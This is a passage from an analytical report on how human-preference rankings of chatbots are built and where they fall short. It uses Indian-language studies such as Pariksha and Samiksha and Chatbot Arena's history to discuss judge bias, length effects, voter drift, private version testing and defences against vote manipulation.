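Judges agreed slightly less on cultural prompts than on health and finance prompts. One Telugu prompt asked why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. People from different families could reasonably want different answers, so some of the extra disagreement may reflect real differences in preference. The difference in agreement is small, though, and each language had only ten cultural prompts.

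When Watts and colleagues showed the same two answers in the opposite order, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, so position hardly mattered. This consistency also suggests that many disagreements between judges probably came from lasting differences in taste or strictness, assuming the same people judged both versions. If random slips were the only cause, two majority verdicts, each from three judges, would match at most about 84% of the time, ignoring ties.

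Samiksha's judges showed no overall position bias either, choosing the first answer in 37.6% of comparisons and the second in 38.1%. Assamese judges slightly favoured the first, by 39.2% to 36.1%.

Length had more influence. In Pariksha, when one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. The advantage shrank when the difference was over 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers contained gibberish. A 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead, more than the typical gap between neighbouring models in Pariksha's Kannada ranking. But a longer answer often contains something useful that the shorter one lacks. To measure the bias alone, researchers would have to pad an answer without adding information and see whether people still preferred it.

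Judges can agree because they share a bias. In Samiksha, Bhat and colleagues had two people judge the same material, and the top three models were the same whichever person's verdicts they used. This is good evidence that the result wasn't luck, but the judges would also have agreed if both were impressed by the same formal tone.

### What a vote leaves out

When both answers in a Pariksha comparison contained invented facts, people still chose a winner 53% of the time. Careful judges could do this too, because one wrong detail was enough for an answer to count as containing invented facts, and the instructions discouraged ties. A judge who sees one answer with a wrong date and another that is entirely made up should choose the first. But the winning model then gets as much credit as it would for a correct answer.

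Samiksha's judges chose "both good" in only 0.6% of comparisons. When two answers were acceptable, they almost always picked a winner, perhaps because of its tone or a single helpful example. A slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so a model that is usually a little more pleasant can rank far above one that is almost as useful.

### Why did GPT-5 come both last and second?

GPT-5 came last of 14 models when Samiksha's judges rated answers one at a time, and second when they compared them two at a time. Several explanations are possible, and some can be tested against the published figures.

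The rating form may have penalised long answers, but this can't be the main reason GPT-5 scored below the leader, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. The form's content question lists being repetitive or too long as a fault, and Bhat and colleagues describe GPT-5's answers as wordy and full of jargon. GPT-5 averaged 0.25 less than Qwen per question, or one point over the four questions. Content accounts for at most 0.23 of that point, because Qwen had the best content score and the worst, Aya's, was only 0.23 lower. GPT-5 came last on language and trust, and neither question mentions length.

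Length could still have lowered GPT-5's ratings indirectly, because the form counts faults. If every 100 words had a 10% chance of containing a noticeable language mistake, a 400-word answer, the longest that the instructions allowed, would have a 34% chance of losing a mark. When comparing two answers, a judge might forgive the mistake because the longer one covers more. This would explain both of GPT-5's results. Bhat and colleagues could test it by checking whether GPT-5's longer answers got lower ratings but won more comparisons.

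Unequal samples are a less likely explanation. Five models had about 4,000 standalone ratings each and the rest had about 1,000. Even if individual scores varied as much as the scale allows, the gap between two models with 1,000 ratings each would have a margin of error of about ±0.09. The true margin is wider because the same people rated many answers, but it would have to be nearly three times ±0.09 to explain a gap of 0.25. The mix of languages isn't a good explanation either, since GPT-5 missed the top five in every language and came eighth even in Hindi.

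The 14 models' average scores cover a narrow range, with a standard deviation of only 0.06, so models in the middle could easily change places. GPT-5 was about 0.14 below the average, more than two standard deviations, so a second round of ratings would probably still put it near the bottom, though it might not be last.

Judges could also say they were unable to assess local context because nobody in their area would ask that question. The published rules score this reply as −1 but don't specify whether it is left out of the average. If it is included, an otherwise perfect answer falls from 3 to 2. The reply depends on the question, not the model, so it should add noise to every model's score rather than affect GPT-5 in particular.

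The most plausible explanation is that the two tasks give different weight to the same faults. The form weights language as heavily as content and counts a minor fault as much as a serious one. In the healthcare pilot, Hamna and colleagues told people comparing answers to follow their personal preference and gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good. If the full study did the same, a judge could overlook some clumsy Gujarati in an answer that solved the problem. Confirming this would require both kinds of verdict on the same answers, which the published averages don't provide.

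The language ratings are probably more useful to a government office that wants clear public notices, while the comparisons are a better guide for a company that wants to know which chatbot people would choose.

### Trust instead of accuracy

Samiksha asked about trust because the pilot's judges had found it hard to say whether an answer was factually correct. In the full study, Bhat and colleagues asked judges to imagine they had posed the question themselves, and to say whether they would trust the answer completely (3 points), trust it only after checking it themselves or with someone they knew (2), or want an expert to check it (1).

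Asking people whether they would trust an answer is fairer than asking whether it is true, which they may be unable to tell, but it measures how convincing the answer is. In the pilot, a Kannada speaker with diabetes who disliked taking tablets asked how to control the disease without them. Suppose one answer cheerfully recommends a diet and says tablets are unnecessary. Another says that diet helps but that stopping tablets without seeing a doctor is dangerous, and it uses a medical term the judge doesn't know. The first could get the full 3 marks on all four questions. The second might get 3 for content, 2 for language, 2 for trust and 3 for local context, an average of 2.5. The dangerous answer would win by 0.5, twice the gap between the best and worst models in the study.

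Samiksha's judges showed some scepticism. They trusted legal answers least, even those with good marks for content and language. But low trust scores may reflect the subject more than the model, since a sensible person wants a lawyer to check any legal advice.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) found that trust was also hard to compare. Their study, HUMAINE, covered 28 models and 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two models at once and then compared them. Only 10% declared a tie when choosing the overall winner, but 65% did on trust, ethics and safety. Most everyday conversations probably gave them little evidence about safety. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety with conversations designed for the purpose.

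A preference ranking is therefore a poor basis for deciding which chatbot gives safer medical or legal advice. It can still show which chatbot people find easier to understand, and that also matters because correct advice is of little use to someone who can't follow it.

### What lay judges and experts can each do

Lay judges and experts may want opposite things. Samiksha's rating form penalised answers that left out important details, while the healthcare experts in its workshops wanted chatbots to avoid recommending doses. A model that followed the experts' advice could lose a mark for being incomplete. The experts also preferred bullet points to long descriptions and wanted an empathetic tone and affordable suggestions, and ordinary users might well agree with them on these points.

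Lay judges can also disagree about practical advice. When a Malayalam speaker asked where to apply for a safe and reliable home loan, one judge rated the answer highly for trust and local relevance, while the other rated it low on both. Samiksha's judges disagreed more about finance than about any other subject. Asking more lay judges would show how common each view is, but a loan adviser could say whether the lender was reliable.

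IndQA builds experts' knowledge into its marking criteria in advance, and OpenAI had other experts review the ideal answers. But fixed criteria can't cover bad advice that nobody expected.

A medical ranking could use both experts and lay judges. Experts would first check a random sample of each model's answers for dangerous errors, and lay judges would then compare the models that passed. If an expert finds no dangerous errors in 300 answers, we can be 95% confident that the model's true rate of dangerous errors is below about 1%. For 14 models, that means reading 4,200 answers in each language. This is a lot of work for organisations with little spare time, but far less than doing all the judging.

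### Who are the judges?

Indic LLM-Arena, which Khan describes as crowd-sourced, relies on volunteers but has not published their ages, education or home states. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar problem with the French government's voting site, whose ranking, public since November 2025, depends on who visits and what they ask. It calls the positions "indicative rather than definitive".

Karya reaches people who are less likely to find a voting site themselves, but its judges vary between studies. Most of the Pariksha judges who gave feedback had never worked with a language model's answers before, whereas everyone in the group that wrote questions for the healthcare pilot used chatbots regularly. Newcomers might be more impressed by fluent writing and slower to notice stock phrases than regular users. Of the pilot's 23 evaluators, 12 had also written some of its questions. Those 12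 knew what an answer ought to cover, but people who hadn't written any questions might have wanted something else.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, the speech study, has the best published figures on raters in India. Of its 1,915 raters, 1,148 (60%) were women.

| Age group | Raters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 885 | 46% |
| 25–40 | 916 | 48% |
| 40–65 | 114 | 6% |

People over 40 make up far more than 6% of India's adults. The study averaged only about 11 raters per language from the oldest group, and had none over 65. Older people might well prefer slower or clearer speech, but so few raters could hardly affect the ranking. The study compares rankings by language, subject and type of text, but not by age.

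### Do different groups rank models differently?

Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE to answer this question. They recruited participants by age, ethnic group and political affiliation, then measured how far each model's rank in a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older participants than younger ones, and came first in the older groups in both countries.

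Some of this movement is probably due to chance, because each group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons. By the earlier formula, a separate ranking of 28 models with that many votes could reliably detect only gaps of about 100 points or more. HUMAINE's method reduces this problem by also using evidence from other groups. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect of age, because rankings moved about half as much by politics and ethnicity, where the samples were similar in size.

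*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports substantial differences between groups on LMArena, measured by how often two groups prefer opposite models in the same pair. Small groups will often disagree by chance about models that are nearly equal, so this measure needs some care. The paper also uses a later, larger HUMAINE dataset, from which it keeps 15 models. The largest ethnic group has 14,266 votes on these models and the smallest has only 1,392, which is barely enough to detect a 100-point gap.

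No comparable study appears to have been published in India. The relevant groups there would also be different, since British party affiliation does not explain disagreements between a Tamil speaker in Chennai and one in a village near Madurai. Education, income, caste, and whether someone mainly types or speaks to a phone might all matter more. HUMAINE did not divide its participants by education or income.

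### Reweighting the voters

If groups disagree, organisers can weight each group by its share of the population. HUMAINE estimates a shared score for each model and an adjustment for each group, then averages the adjustments, weighted by census figures.

Suppose model A leads B by 40 points among people under 40, and B leads A by 60 among older people. With the speech study's mix of raters, 94% younger and 6% older, A leads by about 34 points overall. But if 40% of users will be older, the correct average is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, so the models tie.

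The correction makes the result less certain because it relies heavily on a few people. If the 114 older raters had to represent 40% of users, the whole panel of 1,915 would be only as precise as a panel of about 620 whose ages matched those of users. Recruiting more older people would work better than giving so much weight to the few who took part.

Reweighting also assumes that older people who vote have similar preferences to those who don't. A retired engineer who enjoys testing chatbots is a poor stand-in for a farmer of the same age who has never used one. HUMAINE has this problem too, since its participants came from Prolific, the company that ran the study, which recruits people for paid online research. In India, the weights would also be uncertain because the 2011 census is so old.

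### Controlling for length and formatting

Organisers can also estimate how much voters are influenced by an answer's appearance and subtract that effect. This is usually called style control. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the chance of A winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a* − *cL*)/400))

where *a* and *b* are the models' scores, *L* is how many more words A's answer has than B's, and *c* is the advantage of each extra word in Elo points. The program estimates *c* from the votes at the same time as the scores. Similar terms can cover headings, bullet points and bold text.

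Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are always 50 words longer. If *c* is 0.7 points per word, length accounts for 35 of those points, and A's adjusted lead is 35. If their answers were the same length, we would expect A to win about 55% of the time.

The program can estimate *c* because a model's answers vary in length. If A does better when its answer is unusually long, some of its success probably comes from length. But A might also write more on subjects it handles well. The formula doesn't separate useful detail from padding, so it may penalise a model for being thorough. Correcting for formatting has the same problem. Pariksha's judges liked well-formatted answers, and so did Samiksha's healthcare experts, probably because those answers were easier to read.

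An Indian ranking would need to estimate these effects separately for each language. Tamil and Malayalam often use one word where English or Hindi uses several, so 50 extra words don't add the same amount of reading in every language. In a language with few votes, the estimate of *c* could be too uncertain to improve the ranking. Publishing the ranking both with and without the style adjustment would be safer, since a large difference between the two would show readers that the order depends on style.

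Style control also can't resolve real disagreement between voters. If half want short answers and half want long ones, the average effect of length is close to zero. Style control would then change the ranking very little, and half the voters would still get answers they dislike.

### A ranking for people who disagree

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, proposes a ranking in which every large group of users can find a model it likes near the top. In the paper's example, 60% of users rank six models in alphabetical order, from *a* to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley-Terry ranking follows the majority and puts *a*, *b* and *c* in the top three, the three models the minority likes least.

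In their second example, everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, so the same top three suits everybody. But both populations produce identical win rates for every pair of models, so no method that uses only those rates can tell them apart, however many people vote. Organisers need several choices from the same person, which would show that people who prefer *f* to *a* also prefer it to *b* and *c*.

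Haghtalab and colleagues use a rule called local stability. A list of *k* models is stable if, for each model outside it, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to all *k*. In the first example, 40% of users prefer *f* to the whole top three. This is more than a third, so the list is not stable until *f* moves into the top three. Their method builds a stable list by choosing a few models, finding the users who like none of them much, choosing more models for those users, and repeating.

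They tested this with simulated users based on votes for LMArena's 20 leading models. Each user followed the ranking for one of 20 kinds of prompt, with some random variation. When the variation was small, the ordinary ranking failed the rule for its top four and top five. With moderate variation, it failed only for its top five, and with a lot of variation it passed at every length. The new method's rankings passed in every case. Real users write more than one kind of prompt, so these simulated groups may be more sharply divided than real ones.

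The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a single list, it limits the dissatisfied group to roughly 16/*k* of users, which is more than 100% for a top ten and so guarantees nothing. The method also assumes that each person's preferences are consistent. It has to choose each person's comparisons as their answers come in, so organisers can't apply it to votes they already have, and few visitors to an open site would stay long enough. It would be easier to use with Karya's workers, who already judge many answers each.

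Readers could also misunderstand the ranking. Model *f* might appear third although 60% of users like it least, and someone who chose it for its rank would probably be disappointed. A label showing which users prefer each model would help, but organisers can add one only if they know something about the voters.

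## Why does a ranking change over time, and who can influence it?

A model's rank can change even if the model stays the same. Better competitors may have joined, visitors may be asking different questions or judging more strictly, or the organisers may have changed how they count votes. Companies can also improve their position by testing many versions and entering only the best one, and dishonest voters can try to push a model up or down.

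### New versions under old names

When a company updates a model on its own servers, people cast the old votes for a version that no longer exists. When LMSYS separated the votes for GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions, their ratings were 49 points apart. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were only 6 points apart, so an update doesn't always change a rating much, but nobody can tell how much it did without separating the votes.

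Combining versions also hides improvements. Suppose a model has 4,000 votes when its developer improves it by 50 points. After another 1,000 votes, its score will have risen by only about 10 points, because four-fifths of the votes were cast on the old version.

### How new prompts can reverse two models

The prompts on an open site change as its visitors change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that languages other than English grew from 23.9% of Chatbot Arena's prompts in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese ranking, then fell back to 6.2%. A new Hindi ranking could attract a similar influx of voters.

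Suppose model A wins 60% of its English comparisons with model B, but 40% of its Hindi ones. Neither model changes during the year, and the site collects 10,000 votes on the pair in each of three months.

| Month | English prompts | Hindi prompts | A's share of wins | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 20% | 56% | A, by 42 points |
| June | 60% | 40% | 52% | A, by 14 |
| December | 40% | 60% | 48% | B, by 14 |

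The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each language model has one fixed strength, so a vote from January counts as much as one from December. Fitted to all 30,000 votes, it puts A ahead of B by 14 points, with a margin of error of only about ±4. This is a precise estimate of A's average lead over the three months, but December's visitors prefer B. Another 10,000 votes from January would reduce the margin of error but make the ranking even less useful to December's visitors.

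Rankings differ between languages. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, ranked 52 models on about 89,000 votes from the site. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places when the researchers ranked models separately for each language family. Grok-4, one of those five, came last among the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic. Chance probably explains part of this, because the researchers included groups with as few as 50 votes, far too few to rank 52 models.

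The mix of subjects also affects the ranking. Programming makes up about 30% of the site's prompts, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), so an influx of people asking for family advice could change the order as much as a new language would.

Retiring models makes these changes harder to correct. Suppose a site retires model C while all its prompts are in English, where A leads C by 70 points. Later all the prompts are in Hindi, and a new model, D, leads A by 70 points. Voters never compare C with D directly, so the Bradley-Terry model adds the two leads and puts D 140 points ahead of C. In Hindi, however, C would also lead A by 70 points, so C and D would tie.

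Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. When they retired one model at that point, the order of the other three changed. They chose the models' strengths themselves, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

### Voters who become harder to please

People's standards can rise as they get used to better models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of unchanged models. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

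Returning voters became stricter, and newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Models also improved, which roughly offset the stricter voting. The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the average model at the end of that period would have scored about 78% against the average model at the start.

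The researchers had labels for each prompt's subject and difficulty but not its text, so some of the rise could come from harder prompts that the labels missed. They also identified voters by IP address, which several people can share. Still, the rise appeared in each of the seven most common languages and on easy English prompts, so harder prompts are unlikely to explain all of it.

The order of the models was more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. But stricter voters can still make gaps look smaller if a site counts "both bad" as half a win for each model. If a model wins 60% of the votes that pick a winner, its rating lead falls from 59 points to 54 as "both bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3% of all votes.

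A repeat of Samiksha would be particularly hard to compare with the original, because judges chose "both bad" in 23.8% of the original comparisons. If the repeat found 30%, the models might have become worse at Indian languages, or the judges might expect more from them.

### What the remedies cost

Organisers can control each kind of drift, but every method uses up votes. The figures here are for one language and exclude ties, except in the row on "both bad" votes.

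| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| List each dated version separately | Updates under an old name | About 380 votes per version to detect a 50-point gap from a rival with a well-known score |
| Count only the last three months' votes | Any gradual change | Three-quarters of a year's votes, which doubles the smallest gap the ranking can detect |
| Keep unchanged "anchor" models in the voting | Stricter voters | About 1,000 votes on the anchors per period to detect a five-point rise in "both bad" |
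| Repeat the same prompts | A changing mix of questions | About 610–760 votes per period to detect a 50-point change in the gap between two models |

Listing versions separately is essential, but it requires more votes than a small language may collect. If 15 models each have four updates a year, the new versions need about 22,800 votes. A site with 1,000 votes a day, spread evenly over 22 languages, would collect only about 16,600 a year in each.

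Counting only recent votes is simple and would put B first in the December example. It also removes from the ranking any model that nobody has judged recently. If a language received 5,300 votes in a year, they would be enough to detect gaps of about 50 points between 15 models, but the last three months' votes alone would be enough to detect only gaps of about 100 points. Counting votes over a longer period is therefore better for a language with few votes, unless its voters or prompts are changing quickly.

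Anchor models work because stricter voters mark down every model. Chen and colleagues used votes on other pairs to estimate how much stricter voters became each month, then subtracted this from each model's own results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Models that organisers can download make the best anchors because no company can change or withdraw them, but they eventually become too weak to be useful. A vote on an anchor rated 400 points below its opponent carries only about a third as much information as a vote on an even match, so organisers have to introduce new anchors while the old ones are still in use.

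Arena also uses anchors for another purpose. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, it has tied the scores in its index of AI agents to a fixed set of established models since 18 November 2026. A model's score no longer drops just because the average model has improved. The index measures how agents behave during tasks, not which ones win votes, and fixing the scale doesn't correct for changes in what users want.

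Repeating prompts suits paid studies, since visitors to an open site want to ask their own questions. The lower figure in the table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts on the same prompt in the two periods, which makes a change easier to detect. The main risk of repeating prompts is that developers will see them and train on them.

An open site can instead weight each language by a fixed share to control only the language mix. With English and Hindi at half each, A and B would tie in all three months of the example. In January, when only a fifth of the prompts were in Hindi, this weighting would require about 56% more votes for the same precision. Publishing separate English and Hindi rankings would be more informative, because it would show that each language has a clear winner.

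### When the scoring changes

Some of the largest movements on Arena came from changes to its ranking method. In August 2024, the site tried correcting its rankings for the length and formatting of answers. The models themselves had not changed, but Arena reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

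The site has also changed which votes it counts. In July 2025, it strengthened its filter for the most repeated prompts. Arena reports that the filter removes about 10% of all votes. The next month, the published vote totals rose because they began to include comparisons with retired models. The scores had always used those comparisons, so the increase did not reflect new evidence.

In January 2026, Arena started applying its filters more consistently. It found little change in the rankings but warned that scores based on fewer votes might move more. The same would be true of a ranking for Odia or Assamese, where removing a few hundred votes could change several positions.

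In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats. Besides introducing biases that Arena corrected, this brought in more long, difficult and coding prompts, and none of these votes were ties. Arena also gradually added such votes from the previous two months, so the scores of models active then could shift even if nobody was still voting on them.

Most of these changes were probably improvements. But a journalist reporting a model's fall from second to fifth needs to know whether users' preferences or the site's formula changed. Organisers can show this by scoring the same votes with both the old and new methods on the day of the change.

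### Testing many versions and publishing one

Companies can also affect a ranking by choosing what to enter. Singh and colleagues studied about two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the site between January and March 2025 by asking unnamed models who made them. A company could test several versions, publish the best score and keep the rest private.

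Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models in the ranking and so had an interest in the outcome. They disclosed this. Their own tests on the site are some of the best evidence in the study.

Even if all the versions are equally good, choosing the best result inflates the score. With 1,000 clear votes against opponents of similar, well-known strength, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points. Some versions will be lucky and others unlucky. The expected score of the luckiest of *k* versions is

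true score + *c* × standard error

where *c* is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.00 for 27.

| Equal versions tested | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

An advantage of 22 points is roughly the typical gap between neighbouring models in Samiksha. It shrinks as the chosen version receives new votes, because the luck in its original votes doesn't affect the new ones. If the site adds 3,000 new votes to the original 1,000, the advantage falls to about 5 points. If the site drops the original votes, the advantage disappears.

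Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The researchers also found that models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while those from Reka, a small company, never appeared in more than 3.3%. More appearances give a company more prompts to learn from. When the researchers trained a small model mostly on data from the site, its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a set of difficult prompts from the same site. Its MMLU score fell slightly, which suggests that it had learned to answer that kind of prompt rather than improved in general.

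They also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones.

### Arena's reply and what changed

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site could handle. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

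Arena had a strong case that the advantage was smaller than the study suggested. The study's simulation showed gains of 50 or even 100 points, but that result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ in quality. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. Arena also correctly pointed out that the scores of the two identical models were within each other's margin of error, but a company that can choose between two scores can still benefit from such random differences.

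Arena argued that if the versions really differ, the site is helping a company find its best model. But the model that Arena's voters prefer may not be the best for everyone. In April 2025, the site had to explain that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in its ranking was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site then added the version that people could download.

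Arena also objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so it didn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. The experiment shows that the site's data is useful for training, but it doesn't show that any company gained 26 percentage points on the live ranking.

Arena has since adopted some of the study's recommendations. In September 2025, it began labelling a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the public release. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits it to publishing a list of retired models. Companies that offer a model on the site before its release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

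But companies can still test several versions and keep the weaker results private, and the policy sets no fixed limit on how many they test. It guarantees only that at least 20% of comparisons will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Volunteers spend a lot of time on comparisons whose results they may never see.

Entry rules also matter to Indian developers. Another version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, accepts only "first-party foundation models" that are available worldwide, so a service available only in India wouldn't qualify. If the rule also excludes models built on another company's model, many of the Indian models in Pariksha wouldn't qualify either.

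### Dishonest votes

Dishonest voters can change a ranking if a site lacks defences against them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that, in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, roughly a thousand votes were enough to shift the ranking in favour of a chosen model or against a competitor. The researchers then worked with the site's developers on defences that, by their analysis, made such an attack substantially more expensive. The thousand-vote figure is therefore a warning for new sites, but it doesn't show how easily someone could manipulate Arena today.

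Languages with few votes are more exposed to false votes, so a site can seem well protected overall while its rankings for Bodo or Santali are easy to distort. The leader of Arena's French ranking in December 2025 had only 377 votes. If a model with that many had won half of them, 50 false votes in its favour would raise its score by about 41 points. With the overall leader's 13,801 votes, the same 50 would raise it by about one point.

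The main defences against vote manipulation are tests that block automated voting, limits on votes from each internet address, user logins, and checks for unusual voting patterns. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

Each defence can also exclude honest people. Students in a hostel may share one internet connection, so a strict limit on votes per IP address would stop most of them from voting. A compulsory login would discourage people who only want to ask a quick question. A site for Indian languages could let anyone chat but count only registered users' votes in its smaller languages, and wait for a minimum number of different voters before publishing each ranking. Paid studies are less vulnerable to manipulation by strangers, because the organisers know who their judges are.

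### How quickly the Indian studies age

Pariksha and Samiksha cover only models that were available when their judges worked. GPT-5, the best-known model in Samiksha, joined Arena's text ranking on 7 August 2025. By 19 November 2026, eight later numbered versions of GPT had joined, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2. Gemma-3-27B, which won Samiksha's comparisons, had a successor in Arena's ranking by April 2026. Someone choosing a chatbot for Marathi speakers today would find few of the models they are considering in either study.

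Samiksha is easier to update than this suggests. People can still download 13 of the 14 models its judges compared, so a new study could use some of them as anchors. With five new models and three old ones of similar strength, detecting a 50-point gap would take about 2,700 clear votes per language, or 29,000 in all 11. Allowing for undecided verdicts raises the total to about 39,000 judgements, which would cost roughly Rs 390,000 at Pariksha's rate of Rs 10 each. The study would need more judgements if the new models were far ahead of the old ones.

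Such a study would show how far the new models had moved ahead. Reusing some of Samiksha's prompts would also help show whether the models had improved or the questions had become easier, provided that developers hadn't trained on those prompts.

Indic LLM-Arena could avoid the problem by adding models as they appear. Khan promises to do this: "Model-building never stops. Neither will our leaderboard." The announcement doesn't cover how the site will treat updated or retired models, how long old votes will count, or whether companies may test private versions. AI4Bharat hasn't published a ranking yet, so it can still settle these rules before any company has a position to defend. A limit on private testing would be especially useful, because if the site received 1,000 votes a day, testing 27 versions with 1,000 votes each would use almost a month of votes.
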